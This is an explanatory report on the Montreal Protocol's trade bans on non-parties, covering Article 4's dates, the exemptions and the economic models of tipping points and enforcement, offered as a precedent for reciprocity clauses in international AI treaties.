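# The Montreal Protocol's trade bans on non-parties as a model for AI reciprocity clauses

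## What was the ozone treaty, and why is it proposed as a model for AI?

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty under which governments agreed to cut, and later to end, their production and use of chemicals that destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere, the best known of which are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). The treaty has 198 parties, or members bound by its terms, and has led to the phase-out of 99 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the UN Environment Programme's *Facts and figures on ozone protection*. It also forbids parties to trade the chemicals, and some goods containing them, with countries that have not joined. Some people who write about AI treaties would like those treaties to include a similar rule.

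### CFCs and the ozone layer

For engineers, CFCs were excellent chemicals because they were cheap to make, non-toxic, non-flammable and very stable. Manufacturers put them in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans, and used them to blow foam and clean circuit boards. Halons, a related group containing bromine, put out fires in computer rooms and aircraft engines. According to *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), a review by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, American companies sold more than $500 million worth of CFCs in 1987, and more than $128 billion of installed equipment in the country relied on them.

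The stability that made CFCs useful also made them harmful. *Twenty Questions and Answers About the Ozone Layer* (Salawitch, McBride and colleagues, 2023) explains how. A gas that escapes from a refrigerator hardly reacts with anything in the lower atmosphere and does not readily dissolve in rain, so it accumulates there until air currents carry it into the stratosphere, which begins 10 to 15 kilometres up. There, ultraviolet sunlight breaks the molecule apart and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, loses it in a later reaction, and can then react with another ozone molecule. A single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules this way. The main ozone-depleting gases last from about one year to a hundred years, so much of the harm comes long after their release.

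Stratospheric ozone absorbs most of the Sun's UV-B, the band of ultraviolet light that raises the risk of skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops and sea life. The OECD estimated that each 1 per cent loss of this ozone increases the UV-B reaching the ground by 1 to 2 per cent.

CFCs last long enough to spread through the whole atmosphere before they break down, so a tonne released in Ohio does the same damage to the ozone layer as a tonne released in Gujarat. Ozone loss is by far the worst over Antarctica each spring, wherever the gas was released. No government could therefore protect the ozone above its own territory by cleaning up only its own industry. Economists call the ozone layer a public good because no country can shut another out of its protection, and one country's use leaves no less for the rest.

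### From Vienna to Montreal

In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland of the University of California, Irvine, published the theory that CFCs could destroy ozone. The United States banned CFC propellants in non-essential aerosols in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. These countries were first movers, states that accept limits before their competitors do, and they acted nine years before the treaty. Negotiations on international controls began in 1981 and went slowly. The United States wanted limits on particular uses, starting with the aerosol uses it had already banned at home, while the European Community preferred a cap on production capacity.

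In March 1985 governments settled for the Vienna Convention, which committed them to joint research and set a procedure for adding binding protocols later, but did not limit any chemical. Two months later the British Antarctic Survey presented evidence of a "hole" in the ozone layer over Antarctica. IISD's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2025) recounts that public health experts immediately warned of more skin cancer and cataracts. Industry began to accept that controls were coming. US industries had argued that no acceptable, affordable alternative existed, but in October 1986 DuPont, the major American producer, announced that substitutes for the main CFCs could be on sale in volume within five years, given the right incentives.

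Negotiators agreed the Protocol on 16 September 1987, and it entered into force on 1 January 1989. Its first limits were modest and covered five CFCs and three halons. Parties had to cut production and consumption of the CFCs to half their 1986 levels by 1998, but only had to freeze production and consumption of the halons. The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. Negotiators limited both production and consumption because limiting only one would have given some regions a commercial advantage over others. Developing countries that used little of the chemicals got ten extra years to comply.

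The original Protocol's 50 per cent cut would not have been enough. Dutch and American researchers, whose work the OECD summarised, estimated that skin cancer incidence would quadruple by 2100 with no restrictions and would still double under the original Protocol. Under the tighter limits of 1992, they expected the increase to peak at about 10 per cent around 2060. The parties had agreed in 1990 to end CFC production and consumption by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for developed countries forward to the end of 1995, with small exemptions for essential uses.

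In September 2009 the Vienna Convention and the Protocol became the first treaties in United Nations history to achieve universal participation, with 196 parties, according to UNEP. The ozone layer is recovering slowly, and UNEP expects ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over the Antarctic. The 2026 Antarctic hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, NOAA (2026), attributed its size to an unusually powerful polar vortex. The hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 levels.

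The OECD found it fairly easy to measure the treaty's overall effect but hard to isolate the share due to the trade measures.

### Free riding and leakage

A treaty of this sort has trouble with holdouts, the states that stay outside while others join, and the trouble comes in two forms.

Free riding means benefiting from others' restraint without exercising any oneself. Suppose a country had stayed out of the Protocol and kept filling its refrigerators with cheap CFCs while the parties paid to convert their factories. The country's citizens would have gained the same protection from ultraviolet light as everyone else as the ozone layer healed, and its manufacturers would have had lower costs.

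Leakage is the shift of a restricted activity from states that limit it to states that do not. A chemical company could have closed a CFC plant in a member country, opened another in a non-party and shipped the gas back to its old customers. World emissions would have stayed the same, and the member country would have lost a factory. Leakage is in one respect worse than free riding, because the treaty's restrictions increase the activity outside it, whereas a free rider may simply carry on as before.

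The Montreal Protocol restricts trade with non-parties to encourage countries to join and to keep production from moving to those that do not, according to UNEP's *The Implications of Becoming or Not Becoming a Party* (2000), a guide for governments that had not yet joined.

### How the treaty entered the AI debate

An AI chip is a processor specialised for training and running AI models, and compute is the amount of calculation such chips supply. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability reached so far, and training one takes a great deal of compute. An open-weight model is one whose weights, the trained parameters that determine how it behaves, are available for anyone to download, copy and run. Weights are a file, so they can move between countries without the physical shipment that chips require.

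Proposals for AI treaties cited the Protocol early on. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a plan to halt unchecked development of the most advanced AI, points to the world's move from CFCs to safer substitutes as a precedent. It also suggests that national moratoria could come first and form the basis for an international treaty. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) is more cautious, attributing the ozone treaty's success to clear scientific agreement on the risk, identifiable alternative technologies, and economic arrangements that dealt with who bore the cost. It says that AI development moves faster, involves more kinds of actor, and has more immediate consequences for competition.

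Trade bans are not among those conditions, and much of the praise for the Protocol in writing on AI is for its science or its funding. Schwab, in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues instead from its trade measures against countries outside the treaty. Schwab thinks the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate failed partly because countries could leave it without penalty, and that an AI treaty should therefore try to make opting out expensive, for instance through conditions on market access.

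*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty text with commentary, draws on past treaties throughout but sensibly limits what it infers from them. It holds that a precedent shows only that governments can carry out a measure of that kind, and that separate arguments, often specific to AI, are needed to show that the measure would work for AI. By that standard, the ozone bans show that a large group of states can agree to cut off trade with outsiders to address a shared risk. Whether similar bans would work for AI depends on how closely AI resembles CFCs in the respects that made the ozone bans effective.

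### The unilateral-handicap objection

Supporters of a trade clause have to answer the familiar argument that a country that restrains its own AI developers only hands the lead to countries that do not. This argument is easy to dismiss when it comes from a company that wants to avoid regulation, but much harder when it comes from someone who accepts that advanced AI could be extremely dangerous.

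If a sufficiently capable AI system could cause a catastrophe, the harm would not stop at the border of the country that built it. A government that holds back its own developers therefore leaves its citizens exposed to systems built elsewhere, while money, skilled staff and military advantage go to the countries that carry on. A lead in AI may also be hard to regain, since capable systems help to build their successors. The country that held back was presumably among the more careful ones, so the most advanced systems end up with less careful developers, and the cautious country has less say over the rules. On this view, restraint by one country may even increase the danger it was meant to reduce.

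The objection is stronger for AI than it was for CFCs. Each tonne of CFCs adds to the ozone damage, so the American aerosol ban of 1978 did some good regardless of what other countries did. If the main danger from AI is that someone builds a system nobody can control, one country's abstention might change only who builds it and when.

Still, it assumes that rivals are close enough behind to take the lead, and that they would press on regardless of what the first mover did. The first assumption might not hold for a country far ahead of the others, which could slow everyone by slowing itself if they depend on its discoveries and chips. A reciprocity clause is meant to change the second by making a state's AI obligations, or the access it gives others, depend on whether other states accept matching obligations.

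### Three kinds of clause

People use the language of reciprocity for rules that work quite differently.

The simplest reciprocity clause is "we will act if you act". A state promises to limit its developers once named rivals have bound themselves to the same limits, and until then it is free to continue. This answers the objection that the state would be restrained alone. The drawback is delay, because each government can wait for the others, and a single important refusal keeps everyone unbound. The promise also requires some way of checking that the rival has really stopped, since a state that holds back because of a false report is restrained alone.

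A government can instead set rules that apply to all sellers in its market. The European Union's AI Act, for example, bars AI systems that do not comply from the EU's internal market, whichever country they come from. Domestic firms are then at no disadvantage to foreign ones when selling at home. Strictly speaking, this is not a reciprocity clause, because access depends on whether the product complies, not on whether the seller's government has accepted any obligations. A foreign developer can build what it likes and sell it elsewhere, or use it privately, without breaking the rule.

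Under the third type, "you lose access if you stay out", members accept limits without waiting for every rival and refuse to trade specified goods with states that have not accepted them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes a plan by Trager and others in which a state could gain certification only if it restricted trade in AI products with uncertified states. The review likens this to the EU AI Act. Both use access to a market as leverage, but trade under the plan would depend on what the exporting state has agreed to, so even a harmless product from an uncertified country could face restrictions.

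The ozone bans are of this "you lose access" type, though they exempted a non-party that could show it was meeting the treaty's limits anyway. Such a clause answers the handicap objection less completely than "we will act if you act", because members carry a burden that holdouts escape, at least for a time. But it also puts pressure on holdouts, which is only as strong as their need for what members can withhold. Under the Protocol, members could withhold CFCs and halons, as well as a market for goods such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. For AI, they could withhold chips, remote use of compute or models located in member countries, and the right to sell AI products there.

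## What trade did the ozone treaty ban, with whom and from when?

The Protocol's trade bans are in Article 4. The 1987 version, in *Article 4* from the Ozone Secretariat (the UN office that administers the treaty), has eight short paragraphs. After five amendments, the Secretariat's current *Article 4* has 26 paragraphs and sub-paragraphs, but most only repeat an original rule for another group of chemicals.

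Paragraphs 1 to 4 restrict trade in the chemicals and in certain goods, and paragraphs 5 to 7 set weaker rules for technology and export subsidies. Paragraphs 8 and 9 determine which countries are treated as non-parties.

### When the treaty could start

The first deadlines in Article 4 ran from the day the Protocol took effect, which depended on a minimum participation clause, a rule that a treaty takes effect only once enough states have joined. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 16*, the Protocol would take effect on 1 January 1989 if at least eleven states or regional organisations, together representing at least two-thirds of the world's estimated 1986 consumption of the controlled chemicals, had ratified it by then. A regional body such as the European Community did not count in addition to its member states. The parent Vienna Convention also had to be in force, which it was from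 September 1988. If these conditions had not been met by 1 January 1989, the Protocol would have taken effect ninety days after they were.

The consumption test was much harder to meet than the other one. Eleven small countries could not have brought the treaty into force by themselves. According to the OECD, American industry used about a third of all the CFCs produced in 1987, so without the United States, nearly every other consuming country would have had to ratify. The test also meant that the treaty's members would make up a large market when the bans began.

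### Imports and exports of the chemicals

Paragraph 1 required each party to ban imports of controlled substances from non-parties by 1 January 1990, one year after the treaty took effect. The controlled substances were then the five CFCs and three halons listed in Annex A. The term covers a chemical on its own or in a mixture, including a cylinder of gas in transit or storage, but not a chemical already inside a manufactured product, such as the coolant in a refrigerator.

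The export ban came three years later, on 1 January 1993, and in the original text it applied only to developing countries that had the ten-year delay, so a developed country could lawfully have kept selling CFCs to non-parties. The parties closed this gap in 1990 with the London Amendment, which forbids every party to export the Annex A chemicals to non-parties from the same date in 1993 (Ozone Secretariat, *Annex II*, 1990). The amendment entered into force on 10 August 1992, less than five months before the export ban was due, according to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993). It binds only the parties that ratify it, so a developed country that had not yet done so could still export to non-parties.

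For three years, then, a non-party could buy CFCs from members but could not sell any to them. After that it could do neither.

Parties could still trade the chemicals among themselves. Developed countries could also produce up to 15 per cent above their own limits to supply the basic needs of developing parties. The OECD explains this allowance as a way to assure those supplies without encouraging new factories. A developing country could therefore keep its suppliers by joining, but stood to lose them in 1993 if it stayed out.

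### How exports count towards a country's limit

The drafters of 1987 did penalise developed countries for exporting to non-parties, through Article 3, which sets out how each country calculates the consumption that the treaty limits. A country multiplies its tonnage of each chemical by the chemical's ozone-depleting potential, which measures its damage relative to CFC-11. A tonne of CFC-11 counts as 1 and a tonne of CFC-115 as 0.6. The country adds up the results for each group of chemicals. Its consumption is production plus imports minus exports, but from 1 January 1993 it may not subtract exports to non-parties (Ozone Secretariat, *Article 3*).

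Suppose a country makes 100 weighted units, imports 10, and exports 30 to parties and 20 to non-parties. While it can deduct all its exports, its calculated consumption is 100 + 10 − 50 = 60, the amount left for use at home. Once it can deduct only exports to parties, its calculated consumption rises by a third, to 100 + 10 − 30 = 80, even though its production and trade haven't changed.

If the country's limit is 60 units, it is now 20 over. It can stop selling to non-parties and make 20 units less, or keep those customers and cut use at home from 60 units to 40. It can also persuade the customers to join the treaty, which would make their 20 units deductible again. According to the OECD, the rule was meant to encourage exporting countries to do this.

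This rule mattered much less after the London Amendment, because most of the exports it penalised became illegal on the day the rule took effect. It still mattered for exporters that had not ratified the amendment.

### Goods that contain the chemicals

Gas inside a refrigerator does not count as a controlled substance, so paragraph 3 covered products separately. It required the parties to list products containing CFCs or halons and then ban imports of those products from non-parties. Without this rule, a non-party could have filled refrigerators with its own CFCs and sold them to parties.

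The parties adopted the list in Nairobi on 21 June 1991. It is in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex D* (1991) and has six entries:

- air conditioning units for cars and trucks, whether or not they are already in a vehicle
- domestic and commercial refrigeration, air conditioning and heat pump equipment, if the coolant or the insulation contains the chemicals
- aerosol products, except medical ones
- portable fire extinguishers
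- insulation boards, panels and pipe covers
- pre-polymers, which are part-made ingredients for plastic foam

Travellers and people moving house could still bring in their own belongings.

Accounts differ on when this ban began. A summary box in the OECD's review dates it from May 1992, while UNEP's guide for non-parties gives 1993. The disagreement comes from confusing the date the list took effect with the date the ban was due. The British government's *Adoption of Annex D* (1993) records that the UN Secretary-General circulated the list on 27 November 1991 and that it took effect on 27 May 1992. Paragraph 3 then gave parties another year to impose the ban, so it was due by 27 May 1993, though any party could act sooner. The main text of the OECD review, unlike its box, also gives parties until a year after May 1992.

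A party could avoid the ban by objecting to the list, and Singapore did so in part. On the day the list took effect, Singapore notified the UN that it was still studying whether it could control all the products. For the time being, it would accept the ban only for aerosols and the refrigeration and air conditioning entry, except household refrigerators and freezers.

The product ban was also narrower than the ban on the chemicals in other ways. It covered only imports, so members could still sell refrigerators containing CFCs to non-parties. In 1997 African governments asked for controls on exports of goods such as used refrigerators, which they believed were prolonging their dependence on outdated technology, but they obtained only a recommendation. The parties never extended the list to other chemicals. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VI/12* gives three reasons for not doing so for the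 group added in London: the parties had moved the phase-out forward from 2000 to 1996, an overwhelming majority of countries had joined, and drawing up a list would have taken more work than any benefit justified. Paragraph 4 would also have let the parties restrict goods made with CFCs but not containing any, but in 1993 they decided not to use this power.

### Factories, know-how and export credit

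Paragraphs 5 and 6, which concern a non-party's ability to make the chemicals itself, are much weaker. Under paragraph 5 of the 1987 text, each party "shall discourage" the export to non-parties of technology for producing or using controlled substances. The London Amendment strengthened this to an undertaking to discourage such exports "to the fullest practicable extent", but still did not ban them. Paragraph 6 is firmer but covers only public money. Parties must not give new subsidies, aid, credits, guarantees or insurance for exports to non-parties of equipment, plants or technology that would help produce the chemicals.

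Article 4 therefore left a company free to sell a CFC plant to a non-party without state support, unless the company's own government prohibited the sale. This looks like a serious gap in a treaty meant to stop production from moving abroad. The import bans partly reduced it, because the plant's new owner could not have sold CFCs, or refrigerators containing them, to parties.

Paragraph 7 exempts technology for recovering, recycling or destroying the chemicals, and for developing substitutes. Parties could therefore help a non-party give up CFCs, including with subsidies, while withholding support for making more.

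### A party for one chemical and a non-party for another

As the parties brought more chemicals under control, they usually added a matching trade ban. Most of these bans take effect a set time after the amendment containing them comes into force, so their dates differ. The Copenhagen Amendment, for example, came into force on 14 June 1994 (United Nations, *Entry into force of the amendment to the Montreal Protocol*, 1994), and its trade ban followed a year later.

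| Chemicals | Source of the trade ban | Imports from non-parties banned | Exports to non-parties banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five CFCs and three halons | Original Protocol; London Amendment (1990) for exports by all parties | 1 January 1990 | 1 January 1993 |
| Ten other CFCs, carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform | London Amendment (1990) | August 1993 | August 1993 |
| HBFCs, a minor group containing bromine | Copenhagen Amendment (1992) | June 1995 | June 1995 |
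| Methyl bromide, a pesticide | Montreal Amendment (1997) | November 2000 | November 2000 |
| HCFCs, milder substitutes for CFCs | Beijing Amendment (1999) | 1 January 2004 | 1 January 2004 |
| HFCs, later substitutes that do not harm ozone | Kigali Amendment (2016) | 1 January 2033 | 1 January 2033 |

Countries ratify each amendment separately, so a country can belong to the Protocol without having joined the latest amendment. Under paragraph 9, also adopted at the London meeting, a "State not party" for a particular chemical includes any state that has not agreed to be bound by the controls on that chemical. The same country can therefore be a party for CFC-12 and a non-party for carbon tetrachloride.

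In 1997 many countries belonged to the Protocol but counted as non-parties for chemicals added later. By the OECD's count, 163 countries had ratified the Protocol, 116 the London Amendment and 72 the Copenhagen Amendment, so 47 members were non-parties for the chemicals added in London. The rule stopped a country from accepting only the easier terms of 1987 and then trading freely in everything the others later agreed to restrict.

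However, only parties that have ratified a ban have to apply it. The 1997 amendment banned trade in methyl bromide with countries outside the Copenhagen amendment. In mid-2000, a few months before the ban began, UNEP counted 176 parties to the Protocol, of which 109 had ratified the Copenhagen amendment and 40 had ratified the 1997 one. On those figures, 40 parties would have had to refuse to trade methyl bromide with 67 others, and the rest had no such duty.

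### Outsiders that met the limits

Paragraph 8 allows trade with a non-party if a meeting of the parties finds that the country is fully complying with the treaty's limits and has submitted data to show it. In 1987 this exception covered only imports from the compliant country, but the London Amendment extended it to exports.

A non-party that wanted the exemption had to comply with Article 4 as well as with the limits, so it had to refuse trade with other non-parties. Otherwise it could have bought CFCs from members and passed them on to those countries. As Article 5 is worded, the ten-year delay for developing countries applies only to a "Party" that qualifies, so a developing country outside the treaty had to meet the limits without the extra time. For such a country, joining was easier than staying out and complying.

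Colombia was the first to use this exemption. It had not yet joined the Protocol when the parties met in Copenhagen in November 1992, weeks before the export ban was due to start, but it had submitted its data and the parties accepted that it was in full compliance. The exemption in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/17B* runs from 1 January 1993 until the day the Protocol and the London Amendment entered into force for Colombia, so the export ban never applied to Colombian buyers.

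At the same meeting the parties offered other non-parties a temporary exemption from the export ban. Under ECOLEX's *Decision IV/17C* (1992), any non-party state that declared full compliance and sent supporting data by 31 March 1993 could be exempt until the next annual meeting, provided it was in fact in compliance. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision V/3* then narrows the exemption to Malta, Jordan, Poland and Turkey, which were completing their ratification of the London Amendment, on condition that they sent fresh data for 1993. It also instructs the Secretariat to remind the countries that had reported that the bans apply to all non-parties. A year later Poland and Turkey had sent the data. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VI/4* asks them for another year's figures if they wanted to keep being treated as parties, and welcomes their plans to ratify in 1995.

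The exemption has mostly served countries that were slow to complete ratification. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decisions on non-Parties in compliance with the Protocol* lists later exemptions under the Beijing Amendment for Belgium, Poland and Portugal, for Tajikistan, and for a group of seven that included Kenya and Bolivia, all of which had already joined the Protocol itself. Still, paragraph 8 meant that a country could avoid the ban by following the Protocol's rules without joining. It had to prove its compliance with data, and in the early cases it had to do so every year.

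### Taiwan

Most governments did not recognise Taiwan as a state, so it could not become a party to the Protocol, and the parties failed to settle its position in Copenhagen. British officials reasoned that if Taiwan was not a state, the ban did not apply to it, because Article 4 bans trade with "any State not party to this Protocol".

The British then asked the European Commission and other member states to agree that Taiwan was not subject to trade controls, according to *Montreal Protocol: Taiwan* (1993), an internal British minute. The European regulation that carried out Article 4 referred to "non-parties", which could include Taiwan, so the British asked the Commission to use the treaty's phrase instead. In a legal adviser's note on the new draft, also titled *Montreal Protocol: Taiwan* (1993), Jill Barrett found that the Commission had made the change in four articles but kept "non-parties"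 in a fifth.

According to another British letter, this reading created no rights or obligations between Taiwan and the parties, which could still impose trade measures if Taiwan's CFC policies did not conform to the treaty. The letter also noted that Taiwan would gain a right to non-discriminatory treatment once it joined the GATT, the world trade agreement of the time. The British solution was convenient, but it made the treatment of an industrial economy depend on a single word and on what members were willing to tolerate. The drafters of an AI clause would have to be more careful, because so many of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan.

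### HFCs and the ban due in 2033

The most recent trade ban, on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), has not started yet. HFCs replaced CFCs in many uses. They do not deplete ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases, and in October 2016 the parties agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to cut them by 80 to 85 per cent over the following decades. This agreement, the Kigali Amendment, entered into force on 1 January 2019.

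By October 2026, 175 of the Protocol's 198 parties, representing more than 92 per cent of the world's population, had ratified the Kigali Amendment, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). The other 23 have less than 8 per cent of the population between them, so neither China nor India is among them. A year earlier, 29 parties had not ratified, based on the 169 ratifications in the Ozone Secretariat's *Status of ratification, acceptance or approval of the Kigali Amendment* (2025).

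The trade ban has its own starting date and minimum number of ratifications. Under the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024), the changes to Article 4 take effect on 1 January 2033 if at least seventy parties have ratified by then, and otherwise ninety days after the seventieth does. With 175 ratifications, the condition is already met, and the United Nations' *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2019), the official record of the treaty, gives the same date. Until then, Article 4 does not stop any party from trading HFCs with the 23 that have not ratified.

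The accounting rule might already apply to some of that trade. The Ozone Secretariat's current text of *Article 3* extends the rule to HFCs, but paragraph 9 defines outsiders chemical by chemical expressly for the purposes of Article 4. The wording leaves unclear whether a country that has joined the Protocol but not Kigali is a "non-Party" when an exporting country calculates its own consumption.

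The HFC trade ban takes effect much more slowly than the 1987 ban on CFCs. Parties had to stop importing CFCs from non-parties one year after the treaty began, when it still required little of its members. The HFC ban will start fourteen years after the Kigali Amendment took effect. By then, most developed countries will have had to cut consumption to 30 per cent of their baseline, and even the developing countries with the latest schedule will have reached their first 10 per cent cut. The ban will also cover less, because the Kigali Amendment doesn't provide for a list of products. After 2033, members could still buy air conditioners filled with HFCs in a country that never ratified.

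## Why would a trade ban make a country join?

A country that stays out of the treaty can free ride on the ozone layer's recovery, but under a trade ban on non-parties it loses trade with members. Scott Barrett, an economist at Columbia University, has argued since the 1990s that such a ban can bring every country into a treaty if enough countries join at the start for the ban to hurt those outside, and if members are willing to enforce it. Every country then joins, so the ban ends up cutting no trade.

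### Ten countries and one treaty

Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, explain the reasoning with a simple model. Suppose there are ten equal countries. Joining the treaty costs a country 5, perhaps for converting its factories. Each country that joins produces a benefit of 1 for every country, including itself. It therefore gets back only 1 of the 5 it spends, and is 4 worse off than if it had stayed out.

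Without a trade rule, no country joins. If all ten joined, each would receive 10 in benefits at a cost of 5, but any one of them could leave, save 5 and lose only 1 in benefits. This is true however many others have joined. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, because each country does better by staying out, but all ten end up worse off than if they had all joined.

Now add trade. Each pair of countries has a trading link worth 1 to each of them, and the treaty allows members to trade only with members. Outsiders can still trade with one another. Let *k* be the number of the other nine countries that have joined. A country that joins has *k* trading links, and one that stays out has 9 − *k*. Joining pays when the extra trade is worth more than the net cost of 4:

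*k* − (9 − *k*) > 4

This simplifies to *k* > 6.5, so a country does better by joining than by staying out once seven of the other nine have joined. This threshold is the tipping point. Each country's total in the table is its benefits plus its trade, minus the cost of joining if it joins.

| Other countries inside | Total if it joins | Total if it stays out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 9 |
| 3 | 2 | 9 |
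| 6 | 8 | 9 |
| 7 | 10 | 9 |
| 9 | 14 | 9 |

An outsider always gets 9, because each country that joins gives it 1 more in benefits but stops trading with it, which takes 1 away. A member gains 1 in benefits and 1 in trade each time another country joins, so its total rises by 2.

Two outcomes are stable. If nobody has joined, a country that joins alone sees its payoff fall from 9 to −4, so no country joins. Once everybody has joined, leaving cuts a country's payoff from 14 to 9, so none leaves. Without the ban, leaving would have raised it from 14 to 18. All ten countries prefer that everybody join, but no country can bring that about alone.

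The unilateral-handicap objection therefore holds in this table only when six or fewer other countries join, since a country that restrains itself is then at a disadvantage. Once seven others have joined, a country is at a disadvantage if it stays out.

The tipping point depends on how much trade is at stake. In Barrett and Dannenberg's formula, it equals half the number of other countries, plus the net cost of joining divided by twice the value of a trading link. Here that is 4.5 + 2 = 6.5. If each link were worth 2, six other members would be enough. If each were worth 0.5, a country would join only after all nine others had. Below about 0.44, the ban fails however many countries sign, because even the last country outside would rather lose all its trade than join. A ban on goods that holdouts hardly need therefore won't work.

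### Why the treaty should wait for enough members

A minimum participation clause can get countries past the tipping point without any of them having to go first, because a country can't lose by ratifying and may gain. Suppose the ten countries agree that the treaty will take effect only when eight have ratified it. If fewer than eight do, nobody has to pay or stop trading, and each country still has its 9. If exactly eight do, each member has seven fellow members and gets 10, which is more than it would get by leaving. Each of the two outsiders would then go from 9 to 12 by joining, so both join and everyone ends up with 14.

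A lower threshold is riskier. With five members, each would get 4 and would want to leave, and no outsider would want to join. With seven, the three outsiders would gain by joining, but until they did, each member would get 8 and would be slightly better off outside. Barrett and Dannenberg's rule allows a threshold of seven, on the grounds that a treaty in force binds its members while the others decide. A threshold of eight works even if members are free to leave.

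This arrangement combines two kinds of reciprocity clause. Until the eighth country ratifies, each country is in effect promising to act if the others do. After that, any country that stays out loses access. The combination deals with the first mover's problem much better than a trade ban could alone, but if three of the ten countries refuse to ratify on any terms, they can stop the treaty from ever starting.

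Barrett and Dannenberg see the ozone treaty's own minimum participation clause as a device of this sort.

The ban in this example cuts trade in both directions. The "climate club" that the economist William Nordhaus proposed in 2015 would instead put tariffs on imports from non-members, who he assumed would have promised not to retaliate. Under that assumption, members lose little by punishing non-members, and in some cases even the first country to join gains from joining. Barrett and Dannenberg don't find the promise believable, since a country facing a tariff does better by imposing one of its own. Once they allow retaliation, the tipping point is always more than half the number of other countries. It is then safer for a government to stay out if it thinks each of the others is as likely to stay out as to join.

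### A test with students

Barrett and Dannenberg tested in the laboratory whether people would reach the better outcome. Their four main treatments involved 400 students at two German universities, in 80 groups of five. In each round, each student handed in a red card to contribute to the public good or a black card not to. The instructions did not mention trade or public goods, and the researchers paid students four euro cents for each token they earned.

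The groups could play either of two games. In the unlinked game, everyone received the full income from trade, and a black card always earned 3 tokens more than a red one. In the linked game, a player earned trade income only from players who had handed in the same colour. The researchers also varied the value of trade. When it was high, a player in the linked game whose four partners all chose red earned 22 tokens for red and 13 for black, and red earned more than black if at least three partners chose it. When it was low, the same player earned 14 tokens for red and 13 for black, and red earned more only if all four partners chose it.

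Each group played five rounds of the unlinked game, then voted four times on which game to play, with five rounds after each vote. In the unilateral treatments, one vote for the linked game was enough to adopt it, and everyone could still play either colour. In the treatments with an agreement, adopting the linked game took three votes out of five when trade was valuable and four out of five when it was not. Those who had voted for it had to play red for the next five rounds, while the others could choose.

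| Treatment | Groups linking after the first vote | Groups linking after the last vote | Red cards in linked groups after the last vote | Average tokens per round in those groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral, high trade value | 80% | 80% | 94% | 21.7 |
| Agreement, high trade value | 50% | 95% | 99% | 21.6 |
| Unilateral, low trade value | 100% | 75% | 72% | 12.4 |
| Agreement, low trade value | 40% | 75% | 100% | 14.0 |

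Students who could link unilaterally did so sooner, but they often failed to coordinate afterwards. With low trade value, all 20 unilateral groups tried linking, and fewer than half succeeded. While linked, they never earned significantly more than groups that stayed unlinked. After an early failure, the group kept failing or gave up on linking in 15 of 18 cases. Groups with an agreement were slower to start, and a quarter of those with low trade value never linked, but the ones that did nearly always succeeded.

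Over the whole experiment, groups with an agreement earned more than groups that linked unilaterally when trade value was low. When trade value was high, earnings did not differ significantly, because the unilateral groups' early start made up for their failures. The worst-performing quarter of groups did better with an agreement in both cases.

Some students voted against linking by agreement, which is a little surprising because they couldn't lose by voting for it. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that the reason was how students believed others would play. A student who expects the others to pick cards more or less at random will think the unlinked game pays better, and the students who never played the linked game did not expect their partners to behave differently in it.

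The voting threshold was not enough by itself. In another version, a majority could choose the linked game, but its supporters did not have to play red. These groups did no better than the unilateral ones. In *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements*, the published version of the study, Barrett and Dannenberg (2022) conclude that success required both a majority and a commitment by that majority. An earlier game of theirs, described in Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, also suggests that commitment matters. Players pledged poker chips towards avoiding a catastrophe and reviewed one another's pledges, as governments do under the Paris Agreement. The reviews led to bigger pledges but barely increased what players gave.

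Five anonymous students are a poor stand-in for governments. The more serious limitation is that the payoff tables applied the loss of trade automatically, so no student had to decide whether to punish someone at their own expense, as members of a real treaty would have to.

### Would members carry out the threat?

Suppose nine of the ten countries have joined. If the nine enforce the ban, each loses its trade with the outsider and gets 12. If they quietly keep trading with it, each gets 13. The outsider would then have all nine trading links and the benefit of nine countries' restraint, for a total of 18, against 14 if it joined. So if it expects the members not to enforce the ban, it will stay out.

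In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, Barrett describes this as a general difficulty with punishment between states. Punishing usually hurts the countries that do it, and a stronger temptation to free ride requires a heavier punishment. Heavier punishments do more harm to the countries imposing them, so other countries are less likely to believe the threat. Cooperation is therefore often harder to achieve where there is most to gain from it.

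Trade rules are easier to enforce than ozone protection, because a violation usually has an identifiable victim with a reason to retaliate. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, gives the example of the tariffs the United States put on steel in 2002. The World Trade Organization (WTO) found them illegal, and the European Union prepared tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a state that mattered in the coming presidential election. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to take effect. When a country free rides on ozone protection, the harm is spread across all countries, so no single government has as much reason to act.

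Leakage can give members a reason to enforce the ban. Suppose that if members keep trading with the outsider, its factories expand to replace some of what members have given up, and that this destroys environmental benefits worth 2 to each member. Each member then gains 1 from trading but loses 2, so its total is 11 if it trades and 12 if it enforces the ban. Members would then enforce the ban for their own sake, and the outsider has good reason to believe they will.

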